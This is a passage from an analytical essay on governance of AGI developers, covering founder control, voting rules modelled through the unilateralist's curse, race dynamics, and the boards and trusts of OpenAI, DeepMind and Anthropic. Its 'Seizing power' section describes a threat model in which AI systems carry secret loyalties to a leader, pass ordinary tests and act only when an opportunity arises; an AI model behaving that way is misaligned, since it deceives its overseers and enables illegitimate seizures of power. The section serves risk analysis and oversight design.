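|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

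Among technology companies, the dual-class listings did 21 points better on the last measure. In other industries the gap was less than two points. This could mean that founder control is especially useful in technology because outsiders find new technology hard to judge, as Goshen and Hamdani's argument would suggest.

Selection could produce the same pattern. Founders with very promising companies can demand extra votes, while founders with mediocre ones have to accept what investors offer. If so, a company's strength leads to founder control, and the good returns would have come without it. Selection may also explain why Ritter and Wasserman seem to disagree. Many founders of small start-ups keep control because no good investor wants to join them, whereas founders of companies about to list keep it because investors are so eager to join.

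The two groups of technology companies also come from different periods. By Ritter's yearly counts, almost half of the dual-class listings date from 2015 or later, compared with only 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class listings took place in 1999 and 2000, just before or during the collapse of the dot-com boom. Comparing each company with similar ones corrects for some of this, though probably not all. The figures are also averages, so a few huge successes can raise them a lot. One company whose shares quintupled would add 1.3 points to the average for all 309.

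Returns are an imperfect measure of governance. If investors expect a founder to misuse her votes, they pay less for the shares on the first day, so their later returns can be normal. Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, which is about what happens after ten or twenty. Adams and Ferreira reviewed two decades of research on dual-class shares and concluded that the evidence on their value is inconclusive.

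### What shareholders do not pay for

We could learn little about safety even from perfect evidence on returns, because shareholders do not bear most of the harm a company does to others. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion in total and bankrupts the company. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected gain is (0.99 × 50) − (0.01 × 1,000), or about $40 billion. The expected result for everyone combined is (0.99 × 50) − (0.01 × 10,000), a loss of about $50 billion.

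Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, such a release would appear in the data as a success, and a founder who refused to make it would appear as a poor manager. Studies like Ritter's therefore can't distinguish a safe company from a lucky one, and they contain no example of the kind of disaster that matters most here.

This also limits what Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy can do for an AGI project. Sharing control makes a project safer for outsiders only if some of the people who gain a say have a reason to care about them, and the remedy transfers power from the founder to the other shareholders, who would profit from the same release. Some of these shareholders may be more willing to take risks than the founder. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), founders may expose a company to excessive risk in pursuit of a fanciful vision, but hedge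 funds also have strong incentives to take high risks, because their managers are paid largely out of the returns.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions are not enough either, if several developers can each take a dangerous step alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take an action that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best, because the most optimistic person goes ahead and is often the one who has made a mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is whoever thought the item was worth most and may well have overpaid.

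Suppose n developers are deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, and doing so would in fact be harmful. Each has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, independently of the others. The chance that one developer gets it right is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a model's weights, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

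If the five decide by majority, at least three have to make the mistake together. The probability of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is about 0.12%, or one chance in 860. Requiring all five to agree makes it one in 3.2 million, but then any member can also block a *good* step. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good step to be harmful, at least one of the five will veto it 23% of the time. The curse has simply changed direction.

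The table gives both kinds of error for five decision rules. The last two columns assume the members misjudge 20% of steps, which may be more realistic for a technology that nobody understands well.

| Rule among five developers | Harmful step taken (5% error) | Good step blocked (5% error) | Harmful step taken (20% error) | Good step blocked (20% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 23% | Under 0.001% | 67% | 0.03% |
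| One person decides for all | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.67% | 26% |
| Each has a veto | Under 0.001% | 23% | 0.03% | 67% |

A simple majority is best if the two errors are equally bad, but often they aren't. A developer can publish a useful release a month late but can't take back dangerous weights after publishing them. So a project could reasonably require four of five votes to release a model and fewer to stop a training run.

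The table also shows that founder control and the curse are separate problems. The chance of the harmful step is 23% because five founders decide separately. Merging their projects under one founder would reduce it to 5%, the chance that one person makes the mistake. If the projects stayed separate but each had a five-member board that decided by majority, the chance that any of them took the step would be about 0.6%. Sharing control within each company could therefore reduce the risk more than a merger that leaves one person in charge.

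A founder who decides alone is more likely to make a harmful choice the more temptations she faces. If she faces twenty harmful temptations and has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each, the chance that she gives in to at least one is 64%. If the decisions instead require a majority of five people, each with the same independent chance of error, it falls to about 2%.

All of these figures depend on the members making their mistakes independently. If the five share one opinion half the time, because they read the same evaluations or follow the same leader, the majority's error rate rises from 0.12% to about 2.6%. If the founder can dismiss her directors, as Musk can at SpaceX, they may vote as she does nearly every time, in which case the board adds little protection. Competition can also raise p itself, since racing teams have a reason to persuade themselves that a shortcut is safe.

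The curse also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose developers estimate the value of a step with normally distributed errors. If the true harm is as large as the standard error of their estimates, each developer has a 16% chance of thinking the step is good, and the chance that at least one of five thinks so is 58%. If the harm is three times as large, the chance for five developers falls to 0.7%. The curse is therefore much more serious for steps whose dangers are hard to see than for obvious catastrophes.

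Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position avoid acting on their own judgement alone. They might discuss their reasons first, take into account that others have chosen not to act, or follow whatever the group would decide. The principle can suppress good initiatives as well as bad ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a dissenting essay, points out that people cite the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. In an AGI consortium, a member that is technically behind could cite it to hold back a better-prepared rival. Members also need to be able to warn the public without a majority's permission, because the majority could vote to hide a danger.

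### Seizing power

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers leaders who, unlike those discussed so far, are dishonest. Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse or tell someone. Once AI systems can do those jobs, a leader may no longer need these people's consent.

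AI systems' secret loyalty to the leader would be hard to detect, because the systems would pass ordinary tests and act for the leader only when an opportunity arose, perhaps after an army or a government had bought them. If they helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Insiders who kept the most capable models to themselves could use vast numbers of copies for hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while everyone else used weaker versions.

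A founder who controls research, computing power and release has much of what each of these methods requires. Staff are now one of the main checks on such a founder. At OpenAI and Thinking Machines, researchers could influence events by leaving or threatening to leave, because the companies needed them. That check weakens as AI takes over the research, so extra votes that seem harmless while a founder depends on a thousand colleagues become more dangerous.

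The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. A plotter would need systems that were capable enough and actually obeyed him, and he would still have to overcome armies, courts and foreign governments. But share structures written today may still be in force when such systems exist, and founders will then have little reason to give up their votes.

Pooling the leading projects in a consortium is meant to keep any founder from controlling one alone, but it would also put the most powerful AI in one place. Separate companies can watch one another, hire each other's whistleblowers, and use their own models to detect or resist an attack. A single project would have no rival of comparable strength, so whoever captured it would face much less opposition.

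The disagreement over merging projects depends on how much rivals lower the chance that a leader's attempt to seize power succeeds. For a rough calculation, let a be the chance that a project's leader makes an attempt, s the chance that it succeeds when there are four rival projects, and S the chance that it succeeds when there are none. With five separate projects, the total risk is about 5as, if it is small. With one project under one leader, it is aS. Merging therefore reduces the risk only if S is less than 5s.

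If a is 10%, s is 5% and S is 50%, the risk is about 2.5% with five separate companies and 5% if they merge. If rivals offer less protection and s is 20%, the risk with separate companies is about 9.6%, and merging nearly halves it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. People who expect rival developers to restrain one another will tend to prefer several projects, while people who expect one developer to pull far ahead will see less benefit in keeping the projects separate.

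The result changes if the merged project has no single leader. If a plot needs three of five members to begin, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing, the chance of an attempt falls to about 0.9% and the total risk to about 0.4%. These estimates are probably too low, because plotters recruit each other, while people making honest mistakes do not. A majority of three could also legally exclude the other two.

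Votes offer no protection if one insider can secretly instruct the AI systems. The members would need to control access to the weights jointly, keep records of what the most capable models do, and let outside experts test those models for hidden loyalties. Forethought's plan for an international project would provide some of this by dividing the encrypted weights among governments. But the project's contractor would still train the models, so the governments would need their own experts inside the company to check whom the models obey.

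## Boards, trusts and charities placed over founders

Experts inside a company can warn of a hidden danger, but if the founder disagrees, someone else has to be able to act on the warning. Several AGI developers have tried to place a body above the people who run the company for this purpose, such as a charity's board, a trust that elects directors, or a committee with power over releases. What such a body can achieve depends on who appoints its members, what it can decide, what it can find out, and who can overrule or abolish it.

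A board, trust or charity needs information, legal power and resolve to restrain a founder, and a weakness in any one of these can undo the other two. Suppose a founder is about to release a dangerous model. The body overseeing her has a 50% chance of learning about the danger in time, an 80% chance that its legal powers cover the case, and a 50% chance of holding firm once staff and investors object. If these chances are independent, it has a 20% chance of stopping the release. Perfect legal drafting would raise that to only 25%, while a 90% chance of learning in time would raise it to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strong charter may achieve little if the people it empowers are badly informed or give in easily to pressure.

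### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders were still trying to secure such a body years after selling their company, when they had little bargaining power left. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, and the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the names of the board's members. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a contract gave this board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the laboratory ever built any. Someone would first have to decide that DeepMind had built AGI, and outsiders could not find out who would make that decision or what would happen if Google rejected it.

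DeepMind's founders also wanted legal independence from Google. According to a Wall Street Journal report from May 2021, they negotiated for years because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One idea was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. In Britain that is usually a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. Its members elect the directors, promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and normally receive no profits. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that an ethics board consisting mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

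Google had little reason to agree. As the owner, it had residual control, and it was funding DeepMind. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have left the code, the chips and most of the money behind. Their position would have been much stronger before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

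Independence from Google would have left open the question of who could overrule DeepMind's founders. Nobody can buy a company that has no shareholders, but if the founders choose its members, no outsider can dismiss the founders. Hassabis later gained considerable practical control without DeepMind becoming legally independent. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of both, although Google can still replace him.

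### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had the formal powers that DeepMind's founders failed to obtain. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and the charity's board kept control when it created a company in 2019 to raise money. The directors owed their duties to the charity's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors could not vote them out. Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive, held one of six board seats and no controlling shares.

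On 17 November 2023, four of the other five directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a licence to much of its technology, so it could offer the staff nearly everything they needed to continue their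 work there.

This left the directors to choose between taking Altman back and keeping him out while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, where no charity would supervise them. The New York Times reported that one director, Helen Toner, had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might be true if the research ended with the company, but in November 2023 it would have moved to Microsoft.

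Altman's position was in some ways the reverse of Musk's at SpaceX. He had almost no formal protection, but he was back at OpenAI within a week of being fired. About 91% of the staff had signed a letter calling for his reinstatement, which would have met even a 90% threshold for overruling the board if OpenAI's rules had given staff that power.

The board also lacked information. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left them no chance to decide whether to release it. They told staff and investors very little about why they had dismissed Altman. They might have kept more of the company together if they had had documented examples to support their reasons, a successor who had agreed to stay, and some assurance from Microsoft about computing power.

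Stokel-Walker notes that the exact dynamics remain contested, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. So the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The employees who rallied behind a popular chief executive might have acted differently if the board had shown them evidence of a serious hazard.

### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

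After the crisis, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have given the charity shares in the business but little control over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had to accept the plan. OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the corporation.

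Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, a power that a 26% shareholder would not normally have alone. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Another condition obtained by the two attorneys general requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

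These rights are stronger than the old board's in one respect, because two public officials can now hold OpenAI to them. No founder can dismiss an attorney general, and the office would not lose staff if OpenAI's employees resigned. But attorneys general have many other duties, and most of the evidence about how a model behaves is inside the company.

OpenAI's chief executive still decides first. As Stokel-Walker explains, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates determines whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but its consent is not required, so a dangerous release that it misses can go ahead. If its approval were required, the company would have to bring every release to the committee and present a case for it.

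The foundation's 26% stake funds its charitable work but also gives it a financial reason to approve risky releases. In the earlier example of a profitable model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, shareholders expect to gain about $40 billion, and the foundation's share would be about $10 billion. A director who thought only about the charity's finances would vote for the release, though people as a whole should expect to lose from it.

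Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, made a similar criticism to Stokel-Walker. She thinks the settlement gives stronger protection than the earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She also pointed out that OpenAI does not have to publish much, so outsiders have trouble judging how well the arrangement works.

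OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between its foundation's board and its company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which gives the foundation an expert who hears what the company's directors hear but has no seat on that board to lose. The two can raise an alarm, but to dismiss the chief executive's allies from the company's board, they would need to persuade fellow foundation directors who also sit on it.

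### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and made their new company a public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for the lasting good of humanity. The founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to supervise the company, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

The trust holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. It carries no other general votes and no claim on profits, and it has no expiry date. The company has five classes of shares in all:

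| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes together | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
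| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg lists four trustees for the five seats. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

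None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. People of such standing may be well placed to resist pressure, but they depend on others to tell them whether a new model is dangerous, and most of the people who know work for the founders.

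The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Since trustees choose their successors, the founders' influence on the trust may last a long time.

The proposed charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trust can fill only three seats entirely by its own choice, which is short of a majority. A refusal could then leave the fourth seat empty.

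A vacant seat had already left the trust without a board majority before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), describes the rules in force in early October, under which the chief executive breaks a tie on the board. One of the four board seats that the trust fills had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and a director elected by investors. If the two groups had disagreed, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to a majority, but it would have lost such a vote because it had not filled the seat.

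### The founders' share

The listing gave the founders a guaranteed majority on most other matters. Just before it, Anthropic was to issue one Class F share to a company called the Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) describes the LLC as having seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of general votes, so Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' control.

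General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Other investors can lose every such vote even if they all agree, as they can against Musk's shares at SpaceX. But here a majority of the continuing founders, rather than one person, decides how to vote the 50.1%, so Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three of the other six.

The number of members needed for a majority falls as founders leave. A majority takes four of six members but only two of three, so two people could come to direct most of Anthropic's general votes.

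If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the votes of Class A shareholders. Suppose six founders remain and they split three against three over a board candidate. If Class A shareholders vote 70% for the candidate and 30% against, the Class F votes split the same way and the candidate wins with 70%. The public decides only when the founders cannot, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle disagreements among themselves, although those who expect the public's support have less reason to compromise.

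The founders need very little of the company's stock to keep this power. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. On those figures, each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. Giving away the 80% they have pledged would leave them with about 2%. A founder can give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would direct 50.1% of the general votes with about 0.2% of the company's stock. A founder with ten-vote shares would need 9.1% of the stock to direct the same proportion of votes.

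A founder who gives shares away gives up the profits from them but can still keep the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities.

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that founders leave the LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Reuters, which had seen an early copy of the prospectus, described the test as two or fewer co-founders "or their successors". If successors count, the share could last much longer than the founders' careers.

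After the share lapses, Class A shareholders will decide general votes. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outside investor who gained a majority of the votes would need several annual elections to replace all the directors elected by general vote, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the share lapses. The founders' control therefore has a planned successor, though the date of the change depends mainly on when they leave.

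According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's first amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November, left the founders' and the trust's shares unchanged. Stokel-Walker described the same division on 19 November, the day of the listing, with 50.1% of general votes for the founders and four of seven directors for the trust.

### How founders and staff can override the trust

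The trust can replace most of the people who supervise the founders, so it matters whether the founders can remove the trust. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in 2023, it disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the trust agreement. loops found no override in the charter as it stood in early October 2026. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

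Critics had worried that investors would use such a power. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, June 2026) attributed that objection to Harvard Law. The founders' share now keeps outside investors below half of the general votes, so those investors cannot win such a vote without the founders, but it does not protect the trust from the founders themselves.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' consent would come through Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders. These shares carry no right to profits and vote only on limited matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises as specified protections. In September, The Information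 had reported a plan to use employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues, according to *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026). Under the filed terms, however, Class A shareholders resolve a deadlock among the founders, so the employees' votes matter mainly as a second consent needed to change the structure.

Whether that lock would hold depends on whom the employees support. They know more about Anthropic's models than outside shareholders do, and those who joined because of its mission might defend the trust if the founders abandoned that mission. But the founders hire and promote them and lead their research, and the employees' shares gain value when the business does well. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023, and more than nine in ten sided with the chief executive against the board.

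The arrangement gives formal votes to employees, who already had real control through their power to leave. A vote has an advantage over the 2023 OpenAI letter because it can be secret and deliberate, whereas the letter circulated over a frantic weekend and signing it was a public act of loyalty. Employees would be a better check with a secret ballot, a waiting period and a right for trustees to address them. A quick show of hands organised by management would add little to the founders' 50.1%.

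The trustees also need someone who can enforce the agreement if the company ignores it. Anthropic set the trust up as a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. An ordinary trust's beneficiaries can sue if the trustees fail them, but humanity as a whole can't, so the agreement has to specify who may go to court. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can all enforce it.

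Outside shareholders can bring a case under the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year beforehand and throughout the case. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so 10% of all its shares would cost about $150 billion. The actual cost of qualifying is somewhat lower because Class N shares, including those Amazon holds, do not vote and so do not count toward the 10%. A large pension fund with 1% of the votes would need partners with another 9% and would have to keep them together for years. If the founders and trustees agreed to neglect the mission, few people outside the company could challenge them under the trust agreement, though shareholders may have other legal remedies.

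Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to the Reuters article that KSL carried. Those provisions preserve the directors' legal duty but give them no one independent to report to, and a hostile holder of the share could replace most of them.

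### Stopping a release at Anthropic

The trust cannot directly order the company to stop. Popular AI points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise, and they can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. This gives them a great deal of power in a slow dispute about the company's direction, but the process may take too long to stop a model release that is only days away.

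Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the first decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. Sharma identifies one exception, which requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' AI creates much of the same risk anyway.

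That exception covers an argument that rival developers could all use to justify a release. Each of five developers could claim that its own model adds little danger because the other four will release something similar, and all five could then go ahead. Anthropic requires the trustees to accept the argument, which gives part of the decision to people who do not profit from it. The founders cannot treat the trustees' silence as approval. But management writes the report and can influence whether it seems to rely heavily on that argument. The rule is also in a company policy, which is normally easier to change than a charter.

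For other releases, the board's role is less clear. Its safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board over a potentially dangerous release. The board could still insist by threatening to dismiss the chief executive, as any board can, but OpenAI's directors found that power hard to use against someone the staff wanted to keep.

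Daniela Amodei adds to the founders' influence over the board by chairing it and sitting on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires companies to have an independent nominating committee but exempts those where one holder controls most of the board elections. Anthropic is eligible for the exemption because of the trust's majority, which is meant to check the founders but has also helped make it possible for one of them to sit on the committee. The trust can still elect anyone to its own seats, subject to the approval rule for one of them.

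The trustees used to have a right to advance notice of some of the company's actions. The charter required this notice, loops found, for steps including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Such notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but it is less useful against a danger inside a model that the company keeps, because that danger can exist without a transfer.

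Delays are expensive, which gives management a reason to resist them. Sharma recommends that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, including the continuing computing bills and the waiting customers. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, over roughly two decades. Paid evenly, these would come to about $11 billion every 90 days, or two-thirds of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The actual payments will vary, and delaying one model would not stop sales of the others.

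Anthropic could afford a pause for some time. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, enough for almost three years of those average payments before other costs. Other obligations make a long delay harder. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, so holding back a profitable model might also cost the company money it was counting on for the next one. If that happened, the trustees would lose nothing personally, but employees would, and their votes could help overrule the trustees.

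## Merger talks and pledges between AGI companies

A delay costs an AGI developer money partly because its customers can buy a rival's model in the meantime. The developer's board or trust can't remove that pressure, because it has no authority over the rival. Two companies would have less reason to hurry if they merged or promised to help whichever of them was ahead. OpenAI has discussed merging with Tesla and with Anthropic, but neither merger took place. In 2018 it also promised to help a rival that was ahead of it.

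### How a race makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

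Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

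s = µ / (en)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the winner's safety. A higher µ makes the race safer because capability then decides more of the outcome, and a team gains relatively little by skimping.

If each of n teams knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), where e is enmity, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If all capabilities are known, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Both values are capped at 1. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The second team gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would drop every precaution to win. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

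The table applies these formulas to a race in which µ is 2, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity 1: nobody knows any capability | Enmity 1: each knows its own | Enmity 1: everyone knows all | Enmity 0.5: nobody knows any capability | Enmity 0.5: each knows its own | Enmity 0.5: everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% | 20% | 44% | 45% |
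| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Halving the enmity between teams reduces the danger about as much as removing two or three of the five teams. Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close.

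This matters for merger talks because each side usually inspects the other's work before agreeing. If the talks fail, two rivals that each knew only their own strength now also know the other's. With two teams and full enmity, that knowledge raises the risk in the table from 33% to 42%.

There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know every team's position than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because a disaster then usually requires every team to be weak.

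### What a merger changes

Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Their formulas also imply that it matters a great deal which groups merge. Suppose enmity is 1 and five teams know that their capabilities are 1.8, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

If the first two merge and keep a capability of 1.8, their lead over the next team grows to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If the last two merge and remain behind, the risk stays at 70%. If the second and third pool their work and reach 1.7, they are only 0.1 behind the leader, and the risk rises to 90%. A merger between two trailing teams can therefore make the race more dangerous, even though it removes a competitor.

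In the model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution because it has nobody to beat. This conclusion depends on ignoring investors, deadlines and leaders who misjudge the danger. The model also counts safe AI as a success for the team that builds it, no matter who within the team ends up in charge. OpenAI's founders disagreed in 2017 about who should be in charge.

### What OpenAI's founders asked for in 2017

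Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. By the summer of 2017, they believed AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware might cost up to $10 billion. The four agreed that a for-profit company was the next step and spent about six weeks negotiating who would own and run it.

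OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to choose those that helped its case. Musk and Altman both testified at a trial in 2026. Their accounts mostly agree on the proposed terms but differ on how long Musk meant to keep control.

| | Equity | Board seats | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | A majority | Four of the first seven | Wanted the post |
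| Altman | Equal shares, perhaps more for cash invested | One | Wanted the post |
| Brockman and Sutskever | Equal shares, perhaps more for cash invested | One each | Questioned both men's reasons for wanting it |

Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" on holding between 50% and 60% of the equity. According to DW, Altman testified that Musk gave an early figure of 90%. Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor, and Altman acknowledged that Musk was offering to put in a lot more money.

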